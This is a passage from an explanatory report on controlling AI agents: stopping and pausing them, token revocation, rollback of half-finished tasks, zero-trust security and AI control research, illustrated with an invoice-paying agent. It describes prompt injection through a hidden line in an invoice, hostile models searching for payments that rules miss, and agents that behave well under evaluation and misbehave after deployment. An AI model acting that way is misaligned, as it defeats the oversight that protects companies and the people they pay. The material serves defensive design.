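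It is safer to refuse the agent's payments first, then cancel its tokens and cut its network connection, and to end the process only after saving a copy of its memory for the investigation. Ending the process first, which may be an employee's instinct, can destroy whatever the agent held in memory and leaves its tokens valid.

Queued jobs are easy to forget when stopping an agent. A company might hold approved payments until five o'clock so that the agent can't leak data through their timing. If the agent is stopped at three, 100 payments may still be waiting, and they will go out at five unless someone removes them. Each sub-agent, queued job and scheduled task should therefore carry the identifier of the task that created it, so that one order can stop them all.

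### How long a stop takes

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives one of the few real figures for how quickly a job can be stopped. It describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the next time that job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache that briefly reuses earlier permission decisions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers.

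OpenAI repeated the 35-second figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. They also apply only to the model's output, so a program that the model started earlier could presumably keep running after the output stops. Control Room covers OpenAI's research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its customer services, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI can't use Control Room. But the company can copy the method by making its own harness get permission from a system outside the harness before each call to the model.

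Access tokens can take much longer to stop. A service normally checks a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued it, so disabling an account doesn't cancel the tokens it already has. Microsoft's Entra addresses this with continuous access evaluation (CAE). According to the security blog Insinuator (2026), Entra and the services that accept its tokens exchange information about security events directly, so a service can reject a token before it expires.

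Microsoft gives the following times in its current documentation:

| Situation | Time until access ends |
|---|---|
| Ordinary token, without CAE | Up to one hour by default |
| With CAE, after an event such as disabling a user's account | Near real time, but sometimes up to 15 minutes |
| With CAE, after a change to an access policy or group membership | Up to a day |

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives a slightly higher normal token lifetime of 60–90 minutes. Tokens under CAE can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on revocation to end access early. If a service ignores the revocation, a stolen token could be useful for more than a day instead of an hour.

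Fast revocation is much more limited for software than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. The developer has to opt in, and fast revocation doesn't work for managed identities, which Azure creates and maintains for programs. An agent that reads the accounts inbox through Graph could therefore lose access to the inbox within minutes but keep access to a separate payment system for an hour.

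Even a supported revocation may not work as expected. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a 2025 test in which requests to Graph still succeeded up to 24 hours after Entra issued the token, even though the tester had deleted the app's identity. Licensing may have been the cause. Administrators can now run a command that marks an app's identity as compromised and so revokes its access, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) cautions that this works only if the app has the right kind of token.

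Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, an obvious alternative to revoking tokens, and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable to use without removing the risk. That objection is weaker for a program that nobody has to log in to, and a token that authorizes only one payment leaves little to revoke.

### What ten minutes of fraud would cost

Suppose the company instead gives the invoice agent an ordinary token for submitting requests to the payment check. A fraudster has persuaded two employees to change the bank accounts listed for several suppliers, and the agent is paying $5,000 a minute into the new accounts. An employee notices after 10 minutes and disables the agent's identity, but a thief has copied the token and keeps using it until it stops working. The check still enforces the limit of one payment a minute.

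| Time from the alarm to the last payment | Payments | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 11 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | $125,000 | $40,000 |
| 60 minutes | 70 | $350,000 | $40,000 |

The faster brake saves $295,000 if the company has no other limit, but nothing if it has the $40,000 daily cap on payments to new or recently changed accounts. The eighth payment reaches the cap two minutes before anyone notices the fraud, and the check blocks every later one. Without the cap, $50,000 would have gone out even if the brake had worked instantly.

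A better way to stop an agent can only shorten the time between someone noticing a problem and the agent stopping. When an agent acts quickly and nobody can reverse its actions, much of the damage happens before anyone notices, so the limits the company sets beforehand matter more than the ability to stop it. For example, an agent with permission to export the whole supplier file can send it to a stranger in a few seconds, faster than any employee will react.

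The company still needs the brake, because the cap resets every day and a fraud that runs past midnight can take another $40,000. The brake is also more useful against slow or repairable mistakes. If the agent sends suppliers wrong answers about their invoices, stopping it on the first morning instead of the fifth prevents several days of errors that the company would have to apologize for.

### What automated trading requires

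Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because their programs can send thousands of orders a second. In the United States, the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires them to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital limit, or if it looks wrong or duplicated. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

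Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost over $460 million in 2012 when its software traded without working limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that code on. When the market opened on 1 August, the old code started sending orders, with no working check for when it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

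Knight's means of stopping its trading system failed at every stage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and couldn't block orders. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

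A faster stop would have helped, but not enough. Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so a stop that took 35 seconds would have let through about 52,000 more. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit that could have stopped them much earlier, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

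The rule was already in force at the time, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first under the rule.

Brokers still make mistakes with these limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that set their limits at unreasonable levels or exempted some types of order. Others raised a limit for a day without making sure it went back down, or let a trading venue choose their limits. The invoice company could easily make the same mistakes. If it raises the $40,000 cap because several suppliers change banks in one week, the higher cap should expire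 automatically.

The comparison is imperfect because a broker can measure most of its exposure in dollars and check it before each order, while an agent that answers customers or edits code can do harm that has no obvious unit. The company may have to limit how many files or messages the agent can handle in an hour, which is a cruder way to contain the damage.

### The half-finished task

Pausing an agent keeps its working memory and its place in the task so that it can continue later, while shutting it down discards both and makes it start again. A pause is better when the alarm may be false or when investigators want to see what the agent was reading. It doesn't permanently solve prompt injection, because the attacker's text stays in the agent's working memory and the agent may keep following it after it resumes.

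*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks that people be able to redirect an agent and reverse its actions, though reversal is the hardest part. The paper describes steps from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down completely.

A database can often avoid half-finished work by treating several changes as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. That isn't practical for a task that lasts for hours and involves a bank, a supplier and an email system. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, an alternative for long transactions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a series of smaller transactions, each paired with a compensating action that can reverse its effects. If the task fails partway, the program normally runs the compensating actions for the completed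 steps in reverse order.

Suppose the invoice agent reserves an invoice in the ledger, pays the supplier and emails a payment notice, and the company then finds that the payment was a duplicate. The compensating actions are to send a correction, ask for a refund and release the reservation. Only releasing the reservation fully reverses the original step. The supplier has already read the first email, and may prefer to deduct the money from its next bill rather than send it back.

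*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance into those the company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. For the invoice agent, the sorting has to depend on who receives the payment. A company can usually recover a duplicate payment from a supplier it has used for ten years, but may never recover the same amount from a fraudster, which is a good reason to put the cap on new and changed accounts. Leaking a bank account number also cannot be undone.

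The company should write the compensating actions itself, as ordinary code. A system called SagaLLM uses a language model to write them, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises it because the model can make them up. A company that stops an agent because it no longer trusts the model shouldn't let the same model decide how to clean up. *POLAR* (2026) instead derives the recovery steps from a formal description of how the tools relate, and shows those steps to a person before the agent acts.

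Few systems offer any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Sometimes the company won't know whether an action happened. If it cuts the agent's connection just after a payment request goes out, the bank may have paid without the company receiving a confirmation. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't show whether the payment went through, because the failure may have come after the bank acted. If the company sends the request again, it could pay the supplier twice.

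The usual way to avoid paying twice is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank refuse any number it has already processed. The bank has to keep the record of these numbers, because a list kept by the company can't stop the bank from processing a repeated request. If the bank doesn't offer this, an employee should check the bank's records for the payment before anyone restarts the task.

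Resuming after a pause can also do damage. OpenAI describes an outage in which a protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computers to its models. Meanwhile, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service, disrupting OpenAI's services for about 30 minutes.

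After a two-day pause, the invoice agent would have 960 invoices waiting. Some orders may have been cancelled during the pause, and an employee may already have paid the most urgent invoices by hand. The payment check should therefore re-examine every waiting payment, including any it approved before the pause, and release those that pass at the normal rate of one a minute.

### When stopping is dangerous

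Switching off the invoice agent is fairly safe because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. But stopping an agent that controls a factory's cooling system could cause a fire, and stopping one that is moving customer records to a new database could leave the records split between the old database and the new one. An attacker would also like to see an agent that defends a network stopped. After Knight's system stopped sending orders, the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted shares and had to bear the loss on them.

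The company has to decide beforehand what a safe state is for such agents. The cooling system might switch to a simple thermostat, and the database agent might finish the record it is copying and then stop. But the company can't let the agent judge when it has reached a safe state, because a compromised agent could keep asking for more time. A separate program should set a deadline and enforce it.

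### False alarms, misuse and drills

Most alarms will probably be false. Suppose an agent makes 120,000 payments in a working year, one of them fraudulent, and a monitor wrongly flags one genuine payment in 1,000. The monitor then produces about 120 false alarms and one real one. If each alarm pauses the agent for 10 minutes, the company loses 20 hours a year. If each alarm shuts the agent down for a day, the company loses the agent for almost half the working year, and someone will soon switch off the monitor.

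An automatic pause that causes little disruption, with a person deciding whether to go further, is therefore more likely to stay in use. Withdrawing access is more disruptive, partly because restoring it takes time. According to Microsoft's documentation, after an administrator re-enables a user's account, Exchange Online typically takes another 35–40 minutes to recognise it.

FINRA describes a similar arrangement for brokers. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. FINRA also recommends that a supervisor check those reasons separately, which makes it harder for a tired employee to release every held order.

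Someone could also use the brake to do harm. A competitor could send strange invoices until the monitor paused the agent, and a dishonest employee could stop payments to a supplier to pressure it. A system that refuses all requests when it breaks, as Control Room does, gives an attacker a reason to break it. That risk is worth taking for payments, where a day's delay costs less than a day's fraud, but not for the cooling system.

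The company can reduce misuse by giving the person responsible for stopping the agent a credential that can only stop it, not approve payments or change rules. One employee should be able to pause the agent, but restarting it should take two, because a wrong restart can do much more harm than a wrong pause. The control layer (the systems outside the model that grant permissions, record actions and stop tasks) should record who pauses the agent and who restarts it.

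The company has to run drills to find out how long it takes to stop an agent. In a drill, a tester could have the agent send one-dollar payments to an account the company owns, without warning the accounts staff, and measure the time from the first payment to the last. The tester should also check whether the agent's old token still works after the stop and whether any jobs are still queued. The company should run at least one drill while the person who usually handles alarms is on holiday.

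## How the design compares with zero-trust security

A company that already has a zero-trust programme will be familiar with separate identities, narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and a way to cut off access. Zero trust is a security approach that checks each request instead of granting access merely because the request comes from inside the network. Much of such a programme also works for AI agents. The main thing missing is a way to judge what an agent does with access it is supposed to have.

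Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and trust whatever was behind it, so an attacker who got through could move freely from one machine to the next. In 2004 an industry group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the approach "zero trust" in 2010. Google built a well-known early version, BeyondCorp, after attackers broke into its network in 2009. Google checked the user and the device whenever someone opened an internal application, so employees could work from any network.

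The standard reference is Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that few strategies will fully meet:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. The company secures all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
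3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. The policy takes account of the requester's identity, software and device, and possibly of behaviour, time and place.
5. The company monitors the security of every device it owns or works with.
6. It checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps re-checking afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

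Two components apply these tenets. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. Rose and colleagues compare them to airport security, where everyone past the checkpoint is trusted equally. The company should therefore put the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. For the invoice agent, the checkpoint belongs in front of the payment system, which is also where a reference monitor would go.

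Microsoft summarizes zero trust in three rules: verify explicitly, use least privilege and assume breach. Its guidance for AI applications applies the first two to agents through separate identities and short-lived tokens. Nadella's instruction to assume that the model is compromised resembles the third rule. The difference is that a breach normally means an attacker has got in, while a model can go wrong without an attacker.

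### A laptop and an agent at the same checkpoint

Suppose an accounts manager opens the supplier file on a company laptop. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point. (NIST calls this program an "agent" too, although it contains no AI.) The decision point checks the manager's identity, whether the job includes access to the file, and whether the laptop has its security updates. It might also check whether the manager usually works at this hour. It approves the request and configures the gateway in front of the file to accept a connection from this laptop. The connection closes when the manager finishes, or earlier if there is a security alert.

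The invoice agent's connection to the payment system goes through the same steps. At 10:02 on a working day, the agent reads an invoice with a hidden line of text that leads it to try to pay an attacker. When it connects to the payment system at 10:03, the decision point checks that the agent has a valid identity, that its machine has every update, that its role includes paying suppliers, and that the request comes during working hours. The hidden text changed none of these facts, so the decision point approves the connection.

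An invoice can also fool a manager, but a manager who reads "pay this account instead" on one doesn't normally take it as an order from the company.

When a request looks suspicious, a zero-trust system can require stronger proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. This is a good defence against a thief with a stolen password. It doesn't help against prompt injection, because the manipulated agent is still the genuine one and will pass every identity check.

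Checking requests against past behaviour helps somewhat more. Rose and colleagues distinguish checks that judge each request separately from contextual ones, which also use the requester's recent history. In their example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and the system sends an alert when the number passes 100. A similar check would catch an invoice agent that suddenly tried to export the whole supplier file. But it could miss one misdirected payment among the agent's 480 that day, about 0.2% of the total, because that payment can match the others in size and time of day.

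The third tenet also allows access for a whole session, and Rose and colleagues accept that the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently". A manager might change two supplier records in an hour, while the agent could make 60 payments over one approved connection. A gateway that only opens and closes connections would not examine any of those payments.

A company can fix this without replacing its zero-trust system. The fourth tenet lets the policy use facts about the situation as well as about the requester, so the company could add to it data labels like those in FIDES, or the rule that the agent may pay only accounts on file. The existing decision point could then serve as the payment check, if it receives the contents of every payment request.

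### Mapping the seven principles

The table below compares Nadella's principles with SP 800-207. A company's own zero-trust programme may include more or less than SP 800-207 does. Readable reasoning has its own row because Nadella calls it non-negotiable but doesn't list it among his seven principles.

| Principle | Verdict | What zero trust supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent controls | Already covered | A policy set by the company and enforced outside the requester | Little, if the check sees every action |
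| Containment | Covered in part | Least privilege, small trusted areas and a way to close connections | Protection of the host from the agent, and a stop for work already under way |
| Observe everything | Covered in part | Records of requests, decisions and traffic | What the model read, and enough detail to reproduce the outcome |
| Verifiability | Covered in part | Continuous checks on devices and adjustment of the rules | Tests of the model's behaviour |
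| Independent auditability | Covered in part | Access records that the requester doesn't write | A check on whether the work was right |
| Model diversity | Absent | Nothing | A second opinion that doesn't share the first model's faults |
| Incident disclosure | Absent | Threat reports coming in | Reports going out to the people affected |
| Readable reasoning | Absent | Nothing | Access to the model's chain of thought |

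The two designs match most clearly in their use of independent controls. Under SP 800-207, the company writes the policy, and the components that apply it communicate over a separate network that ordinary machines can't reach directly. A company can lose this independence later. SP 800-207 noted in 2020 that AI and other software agents were starting to manage security settings, sometimes in place of a human administrator. If an AI administrator runs on the same model as the invoice agent and can edit that agent's permissions, a fault in the model could affect both the agent and the permissions that limit it.

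Zero trust is good at preventing an attacker with a compromised account from spreading through the network. SP 800-207 also describes sandboxes, but they are meant to protect an approved application from a compromised computer, not to protect the computer from a compromised agent. Closing the agent's connection is also an incomplete brake, because it doesn't cancel payments that are already in a queue.

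Zero-trust logs would record that the agent opened an invoice and then connected to the payment system. They wouldn't normally record the white text on the page or the version of the model that read it. An investigator could tell which systems the agent used but not why it paid the wrong account, so zero-trust security only partly covers "observe everything".

Zero-trust checks also leave a gap in verifying a model's behaviour. A zero-trust programme continuously checks devices for known flaws, such as missing updates. The machine running the invoice agent could pass all of these checks while the model on it approved every duplicate invoice, because a scanner can't look up a model's tendency to pay duplicates the way it can look up a missing update.

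Independent auditability seems to be "covered in part". Part of what Nadella asks is that no single model control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it. Zero trust already achieves this for access, because the decision point keeps its own record of what it allowed. But nothing in SP 800-207 establishes whether a payment was correct, so marking auditability as absent would also be reasonable.

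Model diversity has no real counterpart in zero-trust security. Rose and colleagues warn against depending on one supplier's proprietary formats, but their concern is the cost of switching security products. If two copies of the invoice agent have separate identities and permissions, a zero-trust system will treat them as two requesters even though they would miss the same fraud.

Readable reasoning is absent for a good reason: an access check shouldn't approve a payment because the requester gives a persuasive explanation for it.

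SP 800-207 does not cover incident disclosure, but the company probably has legal duties and procedures for telling people about a breach. Those procedures may start only when someone has gained unauthorised access. When the invoice agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, every access was authorised, so the company may not recognise the payment as something it has to disclose.

### Whether Nadella has renamed zero trust

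Nadella's own statements give some support to the view that his design repeats zero-trust practice. He writes "This isn't new!" about the insider controls he borrows. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. A zero-trust programme already provides all three for employees and ordinary software.

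SP 800-207 also includes software among the "subjects" that request access, so the definition already covers AI agents. More than two years before ChatGPT came out, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker could trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker has no right to perform, or steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. On this view, a company that starts a separate programme for AI will pay twice for the same controls and end up with two slightly inconsistent sets of rules.

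The opposite view is that a compromised decision-maker is a different problem from a compromised network. SP 800-207 defines zero trust as a way to make accurate access decisions on a network the company regards as compromised. The aim is to let approved subjects reach the data and exclude "all other subjects (i.e., attackers)", which places attackers among the unapproved. Under Nadella's assumption, the approved subject is the threat, so passing the access check doesn't show whether a request is a good one.

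Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still be able to reach whatever the account is allowed to use. That gap was tolerable for human insiders because few employees are malicious at any one time, but it is much less tolerable if a company has to assume that every agent it runs is compromised. John Sahlin of the US government contractor GDIT likewise argues in *AI Agents Are the New Digital Insiders* (Lasky, 2026) that companies must rethink how they manage privileges for agents.

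The two views fit different kinds of compromise. Zero trust works best against stolen credentials, which are close to the threat it originally addressed. It can also help detect tampering if the agent must prove it is running unmodified software, though that proof won't reveal a fault the model had from the start. Zero trust can limit what the agent reaches if the model makes mistakes, falls for prompt injection or pursues its own aims, but it can't tell a bad request from a good one within those limits.

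Most of the design's controls are zero-trust controls under a new name, but what they have to check is different. Many of the missing checks already exist in accounting, where purchase-order matching and second signatures long predate zero trust. A security team extending its programme to the invoice agent should start by asking the accounts department how it would catch a dishonest clerk. A coding agent is harder to check because fewer of its actions have an independent record to compare them with.

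### What public bodies now recommend for agents

The most complete official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises companies to handle AI security within their existing frameworks and to align the controls on agents with zero trust, including SP 800-207.

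The guidance is stricter than SP 800-207 on several points that matter for agents. A central decision point should check identity and permission for each request, even within an approved session. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the agent's old approvals to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance also recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and having designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action.

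Another recommendation, which comes close to addressing the problem at 10:03, is for companies to watch for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This is hard because somebody has to establish what the agent's objective is. A hidden line in an invoice doesn't change the written task, which is still to pay today's invoices, and a compromised model can report that it is following that task. Comparing the requested action with the company's records is safer than comparing the agent's stated goal with its instructions.

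The agencies are also less wary than Nadella of using models to check other models. They suggest a second agent that validates new tasks against policy, and redundant agents that cross-check one another's outputs. Neither can replace the fixed rules, because models often make the same mistakes.

Many companies will struggle most with the document's advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent reads bank details and can pay out up to $2.4 million a day, so an assessor who applied that advice literally would reject it. Yet the document also recommends requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. The advice makes most sense as a recommendation to start with low-risk tasks and justify each step beyond them. The invoice agent could start by proposing payments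 that employees still make.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can use existing commercial products to identify agents and control their access. The paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference session, still described the project as "planned". NIST staff have also published blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) follows with design tenets. A vendor that claims to meet "NIST's tenets for agents" may be referring only to this second blog post.

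A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, would be more useful to an assessor because it selects and adapts the controls that apply to AI from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It proposes separate versions, called overlays, for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST originally aimed to issue the first public draft, on one type of AI use, early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI.

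The closest official match on disclosure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

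A company that adopts these practices should widen the definition of an incident, which covers only significant actions that break the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A payment caused by a hidden line in an invoice would not count, because an attacker gave the instruction, even though the affected supplier would want to know about it.

These documents differ a great deal in status:

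| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Written for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-207 on zero trust | Final since August 2020 | No, though it covers software that requests access |
| Six-agency guidance on agents | Published on 1 May 2026; advice, not a standard | Yes |
| NIST guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final since 15 September 2026 | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices on incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary | Yes, mainly in training and testing |
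| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 | Yes |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Proposed | Yes |

NIST's (2026) token guidelines, which aim to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, are worth using now because an agent's token is as easy to steal as any other token. But NIST has no final standard written for agents yet, so companies can't show that their agents comply with one.

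### Questions for an existing programme

An assessor can learn more from a test than from a policy document, so most of these questions ask for a demonstration on a copy of the system:

- **Can the agent reach anything without passing an enforcement point?** The assessor should try to connect to the payment system directly from the agent's machine, using the agent's own credentials.
- **Does the programme check each action or each session?** If an administrator withdraws the agent's right to pay one supplier during a session, the next payment to that supplier should fail.
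- **Would any input to the access decision change after the agent reads a malicious invoice?** If none would, the programme relies entirely on the limits it set beforehand.
- **What happens when the system becomes suspicious of an agent?** Another identity check is a poor answer. The system should hold the action or reduce the agent's access until a person has looked at it.
- **Whose behaviour does the system treat as normal?** A baseline taken from clerks may raise alarms about an agent all day, and staff may respond by exempting the agent from monitoring.
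- **Can any AI system change the access rules?** If so, the assessor should find out which model it runs on and who approves its changes.
- **Who would notice a wrong payment that broke no rule?** The company should be able to name a person or a separate record, and show a past error that they caught.
- **Would the company disclose harm from an authorised action?** The assessor can describe a misdirected payment to the incident team and see whether its procedure treats it as an incident.
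- **Which official documents does the vendor cite, and are they final?** For a claim about agents, the assessor should ask for the exact title and date.

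## How the design relates to AI control research

AI control research addresses a case that zero trust does not cover, in which an approved requester is itself the threat. Researchers study how people can get useful work out of an AI model without serious harm, even if the model is deliberately working against them.

The main worry behind this research is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the malfunctions of general-purpose AI. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the report says AI systems could end up outside anyone's control if they developed the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

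*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI control as the second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plans. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended, and control is meant to prevent severe harm if that training fails. The paper treats the model as an "untrusted insider" and adopts measures companies use against dishonest staff, including access control, logging, auditing and sandboxing. Nadella's essay, published 18 months later, makes the same comparison and lists very similar measures.

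Both approaches put safeguards in the system around the model, so neither depends on the model being aligned. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than employees do, which lets a company restrict their access more finely.

### A model that plans and a model that slips

Control research addresses a narrower threat than Nadella does. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the system doesn't know it will cause harm. They exclude mistakes because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, work well against them. They also consider only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. An accidental duplicate payment to a packaging supplier is outside the paper's scope because it is a mistake and because the harm is too small.

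Nadella's assumption covers duplicate payments, poisoned invoices and stolen tokens as well as scheming models. But he doesn't discuss how a model that understood the controls might respond to them. This matters because a careless agent will run into a rule against some kind of bad payment about as often as it makes that mistake, while a hostile agent will look for payments the rule doesn't cover. The rule might therefore catch none of a hostile agent's next 100 attempts, even if it had caught 99 of the last 100 mistakes.

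It therefore makes sense to set the agent's limits as if it were an opponent. A $40,000 cap that holds against a model trying to get past it will also hold against one that misreads an invoice. But tests should cover honest mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Testers who play a thief have no reason to pay an honest supplier twice, so they could attack the system for a month without discovering that it pays duplicate invoices.

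### What developers can see and customers can't

Much AI control research concerns agents that AI developers use themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from Anthropic's own use.

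A developer can retrain a model, examine its weights and read all of its reasoning, while a company that rents the model sees its own transcripts, possibly with only a summary of the reasoning. Open weights help, but the company can't learn from them how the developer trained the model.

Published assessments only partly make up for this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but customers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

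Nadella's focus on permissions suits customers, because permissions are the part of the system they can inspect and change. Customers also know their own business, which gives them an advantage over developers. The invoice company can compare a payment with a purchase order, count the boxes or phone the supplier. A developer who wants to know whether an AI agent did its research honestly may have no such record.

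### Principles and claims that can fail

Control researchers test their defences by assuming the model is hostile. In a control evaluation, as Shah and colleagues describe it, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model or trains it further so that it tries to cause a harmless stand-in for real damage. The developer then measures how often the model succeeds. The test shows what would happen if the model were hostile, but not whether it is.

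That makes it useful against what *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the "agentic insider threat", a misaligned agent that passes every test before deployment and misbehaves only afterwards. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, which follows from its definition of the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. This conclusion applies only to tests of what a model is inclined to do, so the company can still test how much damage its own systems would allow.

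Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and METR raised the same concern in March 2026 about Anthropic's alignment assessments. Control evaluations are less vulnerable to this problem because the red team tells the model to attack. They can still underestimate the danger if the model doesn't show its full ability, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. For the invoice agent, people can write the hostile requests themselves, so this part of the test doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

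Nadella's principles are harder to test. He asks companies to test continuously for failures and attacks, but he doesn't say what result would count as failing. If every "meaningful" action must leave evidence, a company that finds an unrecorded action can always decide it wasn't meaningful.

Developers' own claims can be vague too. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Another is that if a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This second claim is the closest to Nadella's starting assumption, but it is hard to imagine a test that would refute "somewhat likely". It is the only one of the eight claims with "somewhat" in its heading.

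Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this criticism of AI companies generally, arguing that their safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence about risk and publishing as much of it as possible. Still, critics can check whether a written argument supports its conclusion, which they can't do with a list of principles. In May 2026, for example, METR found that a section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion.

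### Models that watch other models

Nadella wants companies to surround unpredictable models with "strong, deterministic system design". He is happy for models to test and verify one another, but warns that a company can end up with "nested black boxes", where an opaque model sits inside an opaque harness and is watched by another opaque model.

Control research relies much more on AI monitors than Nadella's design does. Shah and colleagues argue that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities exceed its overseer's, especially at machine speed and scale, so people will need AI to help them.

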